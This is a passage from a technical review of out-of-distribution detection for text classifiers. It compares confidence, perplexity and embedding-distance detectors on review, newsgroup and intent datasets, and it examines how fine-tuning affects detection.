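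Results also depend on how the classifier uses the examples. In *AutoIntent*, Alekseev, Solomatin and colleagues (2025) compared their library, which tunes confidence thresholds, with two others that had to treat out-of-scope as an extra class. On CLINC150, AutoIntent's out-of-scope F1 was 76.8 percent, while the others scored 48.5 and 40.7 percent. Alekseev and colleagues attribute the advantage to the thresholds. However, the libraries also use different models, and Rodrigues and Vas's RoBERTa reached 73.0 percent with an extra class, so the extra class can't fully explain the low scores. When Arshinov and colleagues gave AutoIntent OOD training examples for BANKING77, its average F1 on the familiar classes fell from 0.869 to 0.774 in the default setting.

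Outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over them for inputs that belong to none of them. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) introduced the method in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* and reported that it helps models detect kinds of unfamiliar input that were absent from training, in both text and images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that features that separate the familiar data from one OOD dataset often don't work for another. In its image experiments, outlier exposure improved detection on most benchmarks with semantic shift, but it made the classifier less accurate on images of familiar classes that looked different from the training images. A voice assistant trained this way might similarly fail to recognize supported requests that are worded unusually.

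*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes an explicit OOD class as a kind of upper bound on what is achievable when engineers know the OOD inputs in advance. They rarely do, and each new feature can change which requests are out of scope. If the assistant gains the ability to report sports results, "how are my sports teams doing" becomes a supported request, but every similar example in the out-of-scope training set still trains the classifier to reject it.

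A more direct test of whether a model detects new kinds of request would leave one of OpenAutoNLU's three levels out of training. Engineers could train on gibberish and requests from another dataset, then measure recall on withheld intents from the same domain. Arshinov and colleagues trained and tested on the same three levels, so even where OOD training helped, their scores don't show how well the model detects a kind of request it wasn't trained on.

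## Reviews from another source: should the classifier reject them?

When a voice assistant receives a request outside its list of intents, any intent it chooses is wrong, so rejecting the request loses no correct answers. A film-review classifier can often label a restaurant review correctly, but researchers who define out-of-distribution (OOD) text by its source still count rejecting the review as correct. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora and colleagues measured how well detectors identify text from a new source and how accurately the classifier labels that text.

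### Confidence and perplexity

Arora and colleagues compared two detectors of about the same size. The first is the small version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the labelled ID data and scored by MSP. The second makes no use of labels. It is GPT-2, an early language model that predicts each token from the ones before it, trained further on the ID texts. Its OOD score is the perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

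$$s_{\text{PPL}}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})\right)$$

If GPT-2 gives every token of a film review a probability of 1/20 and every token of a restaurant review a probability of 1/50, their perplexities are 20 and 50. Unfamiliar names of dishes and places raise perplexity even when the opinion is expressed in familiar words.

Dividing by $T$ is essential. Without it, a 20-token text with a probability of 1/50 per token scores −78, and a 230-token text with a probability of 1/20 per token scores −689. The short text then looks far more familiar, even though its tokens are less probable. When Arora and colleagues left out the division and used IMDB as the reference, the AUROC on SST-2 was close to 0.

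The table gives AUROCs for the three review datasets and for two datasets with withheld classes. DBPedia consists of Wikipedia texts sorted by the type of thing they describe.

| Reference | OOD texts | MSP | Perplexity | Accuracy on reference / OOD texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.662 | 0.979 | 93.8% / 92.0% |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.575 | 0.987 | 93.8% / 94.4% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.826 | 0.969 | 95.5% / 89.2% |
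| IMDB | Yelp | 0.671 | 0.779 | 95.5% / 95.4% |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.859 | 0.989 | 98.2% / 88.9% |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.618 | 0.866 | 98.2% / 93.2% |
| News, 5 subjects | News, 36 other subjects | 0.789 | 0.602 | no correct label |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, 10 other classes | 0.888 | 0.754 | no correct label |

Perplexity does better on all six review pairs, and MSP does better on both datasets with withheld classes. This fits the argument that an ideal classifier's confidence depends only on the features that vary with the label. Praise for a restaurant resembles praise for a film, so the classifier stays confident. Headlines on withheld news subjects come from the same outlet as the others, so their style is familiar to GPT-2, but they contain less evidence for any of the classifier's five labels.

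MSP did best on the two pairs where the classifier lost the most accuracy, and worst on the pair where its accuracy rose. Arora and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated model should be confident when it is right, whatever the source. An AUROC of 0.575 on Yelp is therefore poor if MSP is meant to detect new sources, but roughly what one would hope for if it is meant to detect mistakes.

The evidence for background shift is broader than the evidence for semantic shift. Perplexity also beat MSP on five of the six pairings of the sentence-pair datasets SNLI, MNLI and RTE, and on all 20 pairings of five genres within MNLI, such as fiction and telephone conversations, where MSP never scored above 0.592. The evidence for semantic shift comes from only two pairs, and on DBPedia perplexity had the better FAR95 despite its lower AUROC.

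Arora and colleagues also trained a bag-of-words classifier on reviews from both sources, although a real detector would not have examples from the unfamiliar one. It separated every pair of review datasets with an AUROC of at least 0.998, so vocabulary alone is enough to distinguish the sources. The small RoBERTa's confidence mostly doesn't reflect this difference. MSP separated IMDB from Yelp much better with the large RoBERTa, perhaps because the larger model also learns some background features. That would mean the theoretical limit on confidence holds only loosely for real classifiers.

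### Where both detectors fail

Arora and colleagues ran both detectors on several datasets designed to expose a model's weaknesses. The first row below uses IMDB as the reference, and the others use MNLI.

| Challenge texts | MSP | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews that people edited to reverse the opinion | 0.637 | 0.535 |
| HANS: the sentences share words, but the second doesn't follow | 0.550 | 0.983 |
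| "and true is true" added once | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| "and true is true" added five times | 0.516 | 0.196 |
| A word replaced by its opposite | 0.553 | 0.045 |
| Numerical reasoning | 0.758 | 0.275 |

MSP fails on HANS because the classifier learned a shortcut from its training data, MNLI. When two sentences in MNLI share many words, one usually follows from the other, so the classifier relies on the overlap. In a HANS-style pair, the first sentence might be "The lawyer beside the judge slept" and the second "The judge slept." The second doesn't follow from the first, but the shared words make the classifier confident that it does.

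Perplexity is less reliable for detecting unfamiliar text that repeats itself. A language model predicts a phrase it has just seen with high probability, so repeating "and true is true" lowers perplexity. A sentence followed by a near-copy with one word reversed has the same effect, and GPT-2 gives almost all such pairs a lower perplexity than ordinary ones. HANS pairs also repeat themselves, yet perplexity detects nearly all of them, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. Their stilted template sentences probably raise perplexity more than the repetition lowers it.

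Arora and colleagues classify the edited reviews as semantic shift because the words that signal the label have changed. But an edited review is still a film review with a clear opinion, so a detector that accepts it may not be making a mistake.

### One pair of datasets and three definitions

Whether a classifier trained on IMDB should reject reviews from SST-2 depends on how OOD is defined. IMDB has full-length reviews by ordinary viewers, and SST-2 has short excerpts from professional critics. When Hendrycks and colleagues trained the large RoBERTa on IMDB, it labelled 94.3 percent of IMDB reviews and 91.0 percent of SST-2 reviews correctly. When they trained it on SST-2, its accuracy was 95.6 percent on SST-2 and 92.8 percent on IMDB. They report this as successful generalisation, and hold that a model should generalise to unfamiliar inputs whenever it can and detect those that belong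 to no known class. Zhou and colleagues' rule for OOD inputs is consistent with this view. But Arora and colleagues count SST-2 as OOD for IMDB, as do Uppaal and colleagues.

Suppose 1,000 SST-2 reviews reach the IMDB classifier. A perfect detector would do the following under each definition:

| What the detector should reject | Reviews rejected | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
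| Anything from another source | 1,000 | 910 | 90 |
| Anything outside the trained classes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anything the classifier would get wrong | 90 | 0 | 90 |

One reason to reject reviews from another source is that the classifier may be less accurate on them. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that most researchers take "out-of-distribution" to mean a new class, but some also want to reject covariate shift because it usually causes a significant drop in performance. Arora and colleagues suggest adapting the model instead of detecting the shift when a classifier generalises well, but they prefer the more cautious approach of detecting it in fields such as healthcare, where a wrong answer does more harm. They also cite a classifier of toxic comments whose accuracy was 34.2 percent lower for the worst-served demographic group than on average, so good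 overall accuracy on a new source could hide much lower accuracy for one group.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) adds that a covariate shift can make the task itself ill-posed even when the labels stay the same. It describes a continuum from harmless corruptions to artefacts that invalidate the task, with no universal definition of where the boundary lies. The review datasets contain a mild example, since IMDB leaves out middling ratings while Yelp counts three stars as positive. A classifier trained on IMDB has therefore never learned how to label a lukewarm review. This hardly mattered in Arora and colleagues' test, where accuracy on Yelp was only 0.1 points lower.

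**The case for rejecting only mistakes** is that a correct answer is useful wherever the input came from. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a study of images, calls this approach failure detection. It counts shifted inputs as familiar if the model classifies them correctly, and doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting the rest. *TrustLoRA* (2025) states the rule formally. If $y$ is the true label and $\hat{y}(x)$ the classifier's answer, the ideal decision is

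$$r(x) = \begin{cases} \text{reject} & \text{if } y \text{ is a new class or } \hat{y}(x) \neq y \\ \text{accept} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* raises a related objection to using confidence to detect covariate shift. A model that generalises well should stay confident under a mild shift, so confidence becomes less useful for detecting new sources as the classifier improves. The paper concludes that researchers must treat semantic and covariate shift as separate detection problems.

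The failure rule can be used to grade detectors, but a deployed system can't apply it directly because the true label $y$ is unavailable. The system has to predict its own mistakes instead. *TrustLoRA* finds this difficult under covariate shift because the confidence scores of right and wrong answers overlap, and HANS shows that confidence can be unreliable on the same inputs the classifier gets wrong.

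The cost of a mistake gives one way to decide between the rules. Suppose withholding a correct answer costs 1 and giving a wrong one costs $c$. If the classifier has accuracy $a$ on a source and the system can't tell which answers are wrong, rejecting everything from that source pays off when

$$c > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For the large RoBERTa this threshold is about 10 on SST-2 and about 17 on IMDB. Below 10 the system should answer both kinds of review, and above 17 it should answer neither. Rejecting SST-2 while accepting IMDB makes sense only between those values. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older kind of network, whose accuracy fell from 89.9 to 63.7 percent. For the LSTM, rejecting by source makes sense from about 2 to 9, a much wider range in proportion to its lower end.

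Engineers can make this calculation only because SST-2 has labels. When reviews from a new source first arrive, nobody knows whether the classifier's accuracy on them is 91 percent or 64 percent. A source detector is useful then, even if rejecting every review would be wasteful, because it can prompt someone to label a sample. If the accuracy is near 91 percent, 300 labeled reviews are enough to estimate it to within about 3 percentage points.

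### Eight detectors, and headlines made of shuffled words

Some scores other than perplexity also detect a new source. In *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*, Baran and colleagues tested eight detectors that work on an already trained classifier and need no OOD data. The eight include MSP, energy, the nearest-neighbour distance and ViM, which combines information from the embedding and the logits. They fine-tuned the small RoBERTa five times per dataset, and the table shows the average AUROC.

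| Reference | OOD texts | MSP | Energy | Nearest neighbour | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.853 | 0.843 | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 0.760 | 0.749 | 0.975 | 0.984 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.872 | 0.839 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.757 | 0.750 | 0.878 | 0.801 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 0.795 | 0.792 | 0.847 | 0.886 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.985 | 0.990 |

The two scores that use the embedding beat MSP on every pair, so a fine-tuned classifier's embedding still contains information about the source that isn't reflected in its confidence. Energy, which uses only the logits, did slightly worse than MSP on every pair, but it beat MSP when Baran and colleagues tested semantic shift by training on one broad category of newsgroup posts and testing on others. Two of the remaining methods sometimes did far worse than guessing. KL-Matching, which compares the class probabilities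 with the average profile of each class, scored 0.320 on IMDB against Yelp. DICE, which uses only some of the output layer's weights, scored 0.268 on Yelp against IMDB.

At a fixed threshold, the nearest-neighbour score does worst with SST-2 as the reference. With IMDB as the OOD data, its AUROC is 0.872, but its error rate at the 95 percent threshold is 88.3 percent, worse than MSP's 77.7. Baran and colleagues don't specify whether that threshold is set to classify 95 percent of the SST-2 texts or 95 percent of the IMDB texts correctly, but either way it misclassifies most of the other set. They suspect that ViM in particular has trouble when a model trained on short texts meets long ones. This fits ViM's results on news headlines, which it separated better from SST-2 than from the much longer IMDB reviews.

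These figures also differ from earlier ones for the same pairs. MSP's AUROC on SST-2 against IMDB is 0.662 in Arora and colleagues' paper and 0.832 in Baran and colleagues', although both used the small RoBERTa. Baran and colleagues trained for longer, and their SST-2 texts average under 10 words, about half the length that Chen and colleagues report. More importantly for the dispute over definition, Baran and colleagues give the classifiers' accuracy only on the reference data. Their results show which detector best identifies texts from a new source, but not how many of the rejected reviews the classifier would have labelled correctly.

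Baran and colleagues then made texts that few people would want a classifier to accept. They pooled the words from all the headlines in each news category and redistributed them at random, keeping the number of words in each headline, so a sports headline became a random mix of words from sports headlines. The best detector, nearest neighbour, separated these from real headlines in the seven categories used in training with an AUROC of only 0.676. MSP scored 0.590.

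Jumbled headlines from the withheld categories were much easier to detect. Nearest neighbour scored 0.887 on them, higher than the 0.801 for real headlines from those categories. Baran and colleagues conclude that pre-trained models still tend to behave like bag-of-words models in classification. When the vocabulary is familiar, the classifier hardly responds to the missing grammar.

The jumbled headlines are also a problem for the failure rule. If the dataset's original category counts as the true label, a classifier that labels a jumbled sports headline "sports" is correct, and the detector should accept the text. But Baran and colleagues argue that a business shouldn't process such input automatically. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* warns about this kind of shift, here in text form, where a label formally exists but the task no longer makes sense.

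### Measuring lost accuracy instead

Two benchmarks use the same kind of reference task but measure how much accuracy a model loses on a new source, without requiring it to reject anything. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) keeps the training data of eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, and adds 15 test sets from other sources with the same types of label. For instance, a classifier trained on SST-2 has to label reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and the Indian shopping site Flipkart.

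Sentiment classifiers lose little accuracy on reviews from other sources. The large RoBERTa model fell from 95.9 percent on SST-2 to an average of 93.1 percent on the other sources, and the large ELECTRA model fell from 97.3 to 94.7 percent. People who had seen only a few SST-2 examples scored 92.4 percent on samples of the same outside reviews, and seven of the 19 fine-tuned models did better. For those seven, a detector that rejected all the outside reviews would discard answers at least as reliable as a person's.

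Models transferred much less well when judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The benchmark scores this task by the Matthews correlation between answers and labels, where 0 is chance, and ELECTRA's score fell from 0.74 to 0.38 when the sentences came from school English exams. Some of that drop may come from the labels, because the test sentences are exam questions with right and wrong answers filled in, and a wrong answer can be grammatical. Across all eight tasks, the models' scores fell by 20 percent on average. How many correct answers a detector loses by rejecting inputs from another source therefore depends heavily on the task, and the loss is among the largest on the review datasets that detection researchers favour.

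High accuracy on a new source doesn't prove that a classifier relies on the same words in a review as people do. Yang and colleagues removed words from reviews to see which ones affected the models' answers, then compared those words with the ones annotators had marked as reasons. The large RoBERTa had the lowest overlap of all 19 models, with an F1 of 11 percent, although its accuracy was among the highest. On sentence pairs it had nearly the highest overlap, so overlap may depend on the dataset as much as on the model.

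Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, introduced BOSS, a benchmark whose test sets are chosen to be difficult. According to the survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), it covers five tasks, each with one large and varied ID dataset and three OOD datasets. The OOD datasets must come from distinct sources, differ clearly in meaning from the ID data and cause a marked drop in performance. To compare meanings, Yuan and colleagues average each dataset's embeddings and take the cosine similarity of the averages. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (2024), which reuses the benchmark, lists Amazon reviews as the ID data for sentiment and DynaSent, SST-5 and SemEval as the OOD datasets.

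This selection makes BOSS a demanding test, but its results can't show how often a change of source lowers accuracy, because a dataset on which models kept their accuracy would have been a poor candidate. DynaSent's creators also deliberately collected examples that sentiment models get wrong, so a loss of accuracy there combines the effects of a new source and harder texts. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* avoids this problem in another of its tests by rewriting each ID text in a different style, so that only the style differs between the two sets.

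### Large language models without a fine-tuning set

Yang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 on 1,000 texts per task, giving it one example per label in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. It scored 95.8 percent on SST-2 and 95.9 percent on reviews from the other sources. Yuan and colleagues found that fine-tuned models do better on ID examples, while prompted language models do better on OOD ones. Both results come from models several generations old, but they already suggest that a change of source has little effect on how accurately a large model classifies reviews.

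A prompted model also has no fine-tuning data to define which texts are OOD. Yang and colleagues warn that GPT-3.5 may have been trained on the GLUE-X datasets, in which case the test measures memory as well as generalisation. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its two OOD datasets are unfamiliar to the models it tests.

*aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, changes the texts instead. Its test of unfamiliar style uses 9,592 sentences based on the 872 in SST-2's development set. Some have archaic words, such as "doth" for "do", and others are paraphrased into a different style. A model may still have memorised the original review and its label, but it is less likely to have seen the altered version. The test scores the model on whether it identifies the sentiment, so a model that recognised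 the odd style and declined to answer would get no credit.

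## Newsgroup posts and news topics: detection with and without fine-tuning

Researchers usually fine-tune a classifier before computing out-of-distribution scores from it, assuming that embeddings adapted to the classifier's task are also better for detection. Uppaal and colleagues tested this in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* by computing the same distances between RoBERTa embeddings before and after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the model detected texts from other datasets almost perfectly but was poor at detecting unseen classes from the same dataset. Fine-tuning improved its detection of unseen classes but made texts from other datasets harder to detect.

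### Nine pairs of datasets

Seven of the nine pairs use 20 Newsgroups as the reference and texts from other datasets as OOD. The eighth pairs IMDB with SST-2. The ninth splits NewsCategory, a collection of HuffPost articles sorted by subject, into subjects used for training and subjects withheld, including sport, travel and food. Uppaal and colleagues kept near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" on the same side of the split so that no withheld subject had an obvious counterpart in training.

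The untuned model uses the reference texts only as points to measure distances from, and its weights never change. The researchers compared it with three ways of fine-tuning the small version of RoBERTa for ten epochs:

- cross-entropy alone;
- task-adaptive pre-training (TAPT), which first continues the fill-in-the-blank training on the reference texts for three epochs, then fine-tunes with cross-entropy;
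- cross-entropy plus the supervised contrastive loss that Zhou and colleagues also tried.

The table gives AUROC and then FPR95 (the share of OOD texts missed), both with the Mahalanobis distance.

| Reference | OOD texts | Cross-entropy | TAPT | Contrastive | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.981 / 8.7% | 0.981 / 8.8% | 0.980 / 9.4% | 1.000 / 0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MNLI | 0.968 / 16.6% | 0.964 / 17.5% | 0.970 / 15.6% | 1.000 / 0% |
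| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0.945 / 28.5% | 0.919 / 35.2% | 0.952 / 24.8% | 1.000 / 0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 0.961 / 20.6% | 0.965 / 15.9% | 0.970 / 15.0% | 0.990 / 1.2% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K | 0.962 / 17.5% | 0.956 / 16.7% | 0.955 / 20.1% | 1.000 / 0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0.957 / 23.4% | 0.947 / 24.3% | 0.962 / 21.9% | 1.000 / 0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150 | 0.964 / 18.9% | 0.959 / 21.3% | 0.957 / 23.0% | 1.000 / 0% |
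| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.893 / 61.8% | 0.877 / 68.3% | 0.865 / 80.0% | 0.996 / 0.4% |
| News, trained subjects | News, withheld subjects | 0.887 / 47.9% | 0.876 / 50.2% | 0.877 / 46.7% | 0.550 / 93.9% |

On the seven newsgroup pairs, the model fine-tuned with cross-entropy missed 19 percent of out-of-distribution (OOD) texts on average, while the untuned model missed 0.2 percent. The choice of fine-tuning objective made little difference by comparison. Even with the best of the three objectives, the fine-tuned model missed 24.8 percent of the RTE sentence pairs, while the untuned model detected all of them.

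With the Mahalanobis distance, the untuned model was barely better than guessing on the withheld news subjects. The nearest-neighbour score narrowed the gap between the untuned and fine-tuned models, with an AUROC of 0.816 before fine-tuning and about 0.925 after. One likely reason for the difference is that the Mahalanobis distance only measures how far a text lies from the middle of a class. A story about sport can lie well within the region occupied by news stories and still have no close neighbours there.

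The main table in Uppaal and colleagues' paper prints the same numbers for cross-entropy and the contrastive loss on the news split, so the cross-entropy figures above come from the paper's epoch-by-epoch results. They trained each model once, and support this with averages over three runs for two of the pairs. But those averages match the single-run results to the third decimal place in every cell, which is very unlikely for separately trained models, so they are little help in judging how much results vary between runs. The gap between the tuned and untuned models is probably too large for that variation to matter, but the small differences between objectives may not be meaningful.

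### From one cluster to twenty

Uppaal and colleagues measured angles between embeddings to explain the reversal. The table shows the average angle between the centres of two classes, then the average angle between a text and the centre of its own class. The fine-tuned figures are for models trained with cross-entropy loss.

| Reference | No fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
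| 20 Newsgroups | 1.5° / 4.3° | 90° / 24° | 92° / 14° |
| IMDB | 0.6° / 6.1° | 87° / 22° | 130° / 14° |
| News, trained subjects | 3.1° / 9.2° | 86° / 38° | 92° / 24° |

Before fine-tuning, a newsgroup post lies further from the centre of its own class than the class centres lie from one another, so the twenty subjects overlap in a single cluster. In plots of the embeddings, the RTE and SST-2 texts form their own clusters. Pre-training probably causes this separation, since the best guess for a missing word depends a good deal on whether the text is an email or a film review. A detector can therefore recognise a text from outside the newsgroups without distinguishing between the subjects.

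The angles are small partly because RoBERTa represents texts of all kinds as vectors pointing in similar directions. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* reports an average cosine similarity of 0.999 between CLINC150 requests in the large version of RoBERTa, an angle of roughly 2.4 degrees. The Mahalanobis distance handles this by dividing by the spread of the reference texts, so even a difference of a degree or two can count as large.

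Fine-tuning rewards the model for separating the classes, and within one epoch their centres are about 90 degrees apart. This helps it detect stories on withheld news subjects, because the model has to amplify differences in subject matter to tell the trained subjects apart, and a story on a withheld subject such as sport differs from them in the same way. Before fine-tuning, withheld stories were on average only 0.14 degrees further from the nearest class centre than stories on trained subjects. The difference was 13 degrees after one epoch and 22 after ten.

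The same change makes foreign texts harder to detect. The single cluster has become twenty, with wide gaps between them, and the model assigns every text to one of them. According to Uppaal and colleagues, a foreign text doesn't fit any class perfectly and ends up between the classes it most resembles. That can't be the full explanation, because a text in the middle of a 90-degree gap would be 45 degrees from the nearest centre and easy to detect. The texts that are hard to detect must be those that land close to a class, as an RTE sentence pair about a satellite launch might land near the posts about space.

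The paper's measurements support this reading. As training on IMDB continued from one epoch to ten, the average gap between SST-2 texts and familiar ones grew from 8 to 16 degrees, yet the nearest-neighbour score, which also depends only on angles, went from missing 43 percent of SST-2 texts to missing 74 percent. The average gap can grow even as more foreign texts come to look familiar. Suppose all familiar texts lie within 25 degrees of a class centre and ten foreign texts lie at 30 degrees, so a detector can catch all ten. If three of them then move to 10 degrees and seven to 60, the average rises to 45 degrees, but three now look familiar. Uppaal and colleagues don't publish the distribution of the angles, so this remains a guess about what happened in their models.

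Detection also depends on which layer the embedding comes from. RoBERTa's classification head has an extra layer before the final one, and Zhou and colleagues used the output of that extra layer as their embeddings. When Uppaal and colleagues did the same, the share of RTE texts missed by the cross-entropy model rose from 28.5 to 37.3 percent. This fits the idea that embeddings retain less about where a text came from the closer they are to the labels.

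### When to stop training

Detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) texts gets steadily worse during fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on the reference task, and then the share of OOD texts missed, for the cross-entropy model with the Mahalanobis distance.

| Reference and OOD texts | No fine-tuning | After 1 epoch | After 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 5.3% / 0% | 79.1% / 22.1% | 85.8% / 28.5% |
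| IMDB, SST-2 | 50.0% / 0.4% | 93.8% / 25.4% | 93.9% / 61.8% |
| News, trained and withheld subjects | 5.0% / 93.9% | 74.5% / 62.6% | 89.0% / 47.9% |

Uppaal and colleagues recommend early stopping, or ending training before detection deteriorates too far. On IMDB, this sacrifices almost no accuracy, since nine further epochs raised it by only 0.1 points while more than doubling the share of SST-2 reviews missed. Engineers could find this stopping point without OOD data by watching accuracy on held-out reviews. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one epoch would lower accuracy by nearly 7 points but catch another 6 percent of RTE texts. On the news split, stopping early would worsen both accuracy and Mahalanobis detection.

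Early stopping also recovers only part of the loss, because most of the decline on RTE happens in the first epoch, when the share of inputs missed rises from zero to 22 percent. Detection of withheld news subjects improves just as quickly with the nearest-neighbour score, whose AUROC was 0.927 after one epoch and 0.924 after ten.

The decline affects the distance scores but not maximum softmax probability (MSP), which measures the classifier's confidence. On the RTE texts, MSP's AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.833 over the ten epochs but stayed well below that of the Mahalanobis distance.

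Another way to protect the embeddings is linear probing, which freezes the pre-trained model and trains only the output layer. Detection based on the frozen embeddings does not change, but classification is less accurate. On 20 Newsgroups, the best accuracy Uppaal and colleagues got with linear probing was 61 percent after 100 epochs, compared with 86 percent after 10 epochs of training the whole model. A linear output layer can only separate the twenty subjects with flat boundaries, and their embeddings overlap heavily before fine-tuning.

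### Adding the two distances together

A system could run both models if the untuned one detects foreign texts and the fine-tuned one detects new classes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), from the group behind the Avg-Avg embedding, ran both in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* after finding the same trade-off on a broader set of pairs. Four of their pairs have a background shift: IMDB and SST-2 in both directions, and toxic-comment detection on tweets and on Wikipedia discussions in both directions. The other four withhold classes from two news datasets and two collections of user requests.

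They give the same explanation as for Avg-Avg, that fine-tuning removes general linguistic information. This time they ran the sentence-length and swapped-word tests repeatedly while fine-tuning RoBERTa on SST-2. Accuracy on both tests fell as training went on, and so did the AUROC on IMDB reviews. Because this is only a correlation, they also tried three ways of preserving the original features during fine-tuning. The most effective was to train the output layer first and then the whole model. This cut the share of OOD texts missed under background shift from 81.0 to 60.3 percent, which supports the explanation, but raised the share missed under semantic shift from 33.9 to 41.6 percent.

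Their own method, GNOME, leaves both models as they are. It computes the Mahalanobis distance $d_{\text{pre}}$ from the untuned model and $d_{\text{ft}}$ from the fine-tuned one, puts them on a common scale and takes the average:

$$s_{\text{GNOME}}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{d_{\text{pre}}(x) - m_{\text{pre}}}{\sigma_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{d_{\text{ft}}(x) - m_{\text{ft}}}{\sigma_{\text{ft}}}\right)$$

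Here $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on familiar validation texts, so the method needs no OOD data.

To see why the scaling matters, suppose the untuned distances of familiar texts average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and the fine-tuned distances average 700 with a standard deviation of 100. A foreign text has distances of 100 and 750, and a text from a new class has distances of 52 and 1,200. After scaling, the foreign text scores (5 + 0.5)/2 = 2.75, the new-class text scores (0.2 + 5)/2 = 2.6, and an average familiar text scores 0. Averaging the raw distances would give 425 for the foreign text, 626 for the new-class text and 375 for the familiar one. The raw averages of familiar texts have a standard deviation of about 50, so the foreign text would be hard to distinguish from them.

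The actual results followed the same pattern. Without scaling, GNOME's miss rate was 7 percentage points higher on texts with a background shift and 3 points lower on texts from new classes.

The next table shows the share of OOD texts missed, which Chen and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, call FAR95. In the last two columns, the OOD texts come from other tasks.

| Score | Background shift | Semantic shift | SST-2 as reference | 20 Newsgroups as reference |
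|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% | 48.8% | 15.8% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned with margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% | 29.4% | 18.5% |
| Mahalanobis, no fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% | 35.8% | 0.01% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | 26.0% | 0.01% |

GNOME is a compromise between the untuned and fine-tuned models. It misses more texts than the untuned model under background shift, and slightly more than the fine-tuned model under semantic shift, but it doesn't fail badly under either. This matters because engineers rarely know in advance what kind of unfamiliar text will arrive. When SST-2 is the reference and other tasks are OOD, GNOME outperforms both models, presumably because each catches some texts that the other misses.

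GNOME runs a second model on every input, so for a fair comparison Chen and colleagues also tested combinations of fine-tuned classifiers. Combining the distances from two separately fine-tuned classifiers reduced the average share missed over the eight pairs only from 57.4 to 56.1 percent, and using five reduced it to 55.4 percent. GNOME reached 36.5 percent with two models, so its improvement comes from combining different kinds of embedding.

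Perplexity beat MSP on every pair of review datasets in Arora and colleagues' experiment, but in the broader set of pairs, its AUROC was only 0.346 with tweets as the reference and Wikipedia comments as OOD. Tweets are full of odd spellings and fragments, so Wikipedia prose may well be easier for a language model to predict, even one trained on tweets.

### How much "near perfect" depends on the reference

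The title of Uppaal and colleagues' paper calls pre-trained language models "near perfect" for out-of-domain detection. The evidence is narrower than the nine pairs suggest, because seven of them share one reference dataset. In Chen and colleagues' results, an untuned model missed 0.01 percent of texts from other tasks when the reference was 20 Newsgroups, but the same model with the same scoring method missed 35.8 percent when the reference was SST-2.

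Text length is an obvious possible explanation, as it is for the results in Zhou and colleagues' grid. Newsgroup posts are far longer than most of the OOD texts, while SST-2 texts are about the same length as most of them.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the untuned model missed only 0.01 percent of IMDB reviews when SST-2 was the reference. IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as those in SST-2, and Chen and colleagues remark that length alone could distinguish the two datasets well. In subject, IMDB should be much harder to tell from SST-2 than photo captions or quiz-like questions are, because IMDB and SST-2 both contain film reviews with the same two labels.

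Length isn't the whole explanation. IMDB reviews are not much shorter than newsgroup posts, and Uppaal and colleagues cut every text off at 256 tokens, so a model that responded only to length should have failed to tell the two apart. IMDB was the only one of the seven OOD datasets that the untuned model did not separate perfectly from 20 Newsgroups, but the model missed just 1.2 percent of the reviews, so other features of the posts must help.

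Results on other datasets and models weaken the claim further. With Wikipedia comments as the reference and tweets as OOD, the untuned model missed 74 percent of the tweets. When the two datasets were swapped, it missed 44 percent of the comments. Both pairs involve a change of source, which the untuned model is supposed to be very good at detecting. Across the four background-shift pairs, the large version of RoBERTa missed 59 percent of OOD inputs without fine-tuning, about twice the small version's rate, and BERT missed 61 percent.

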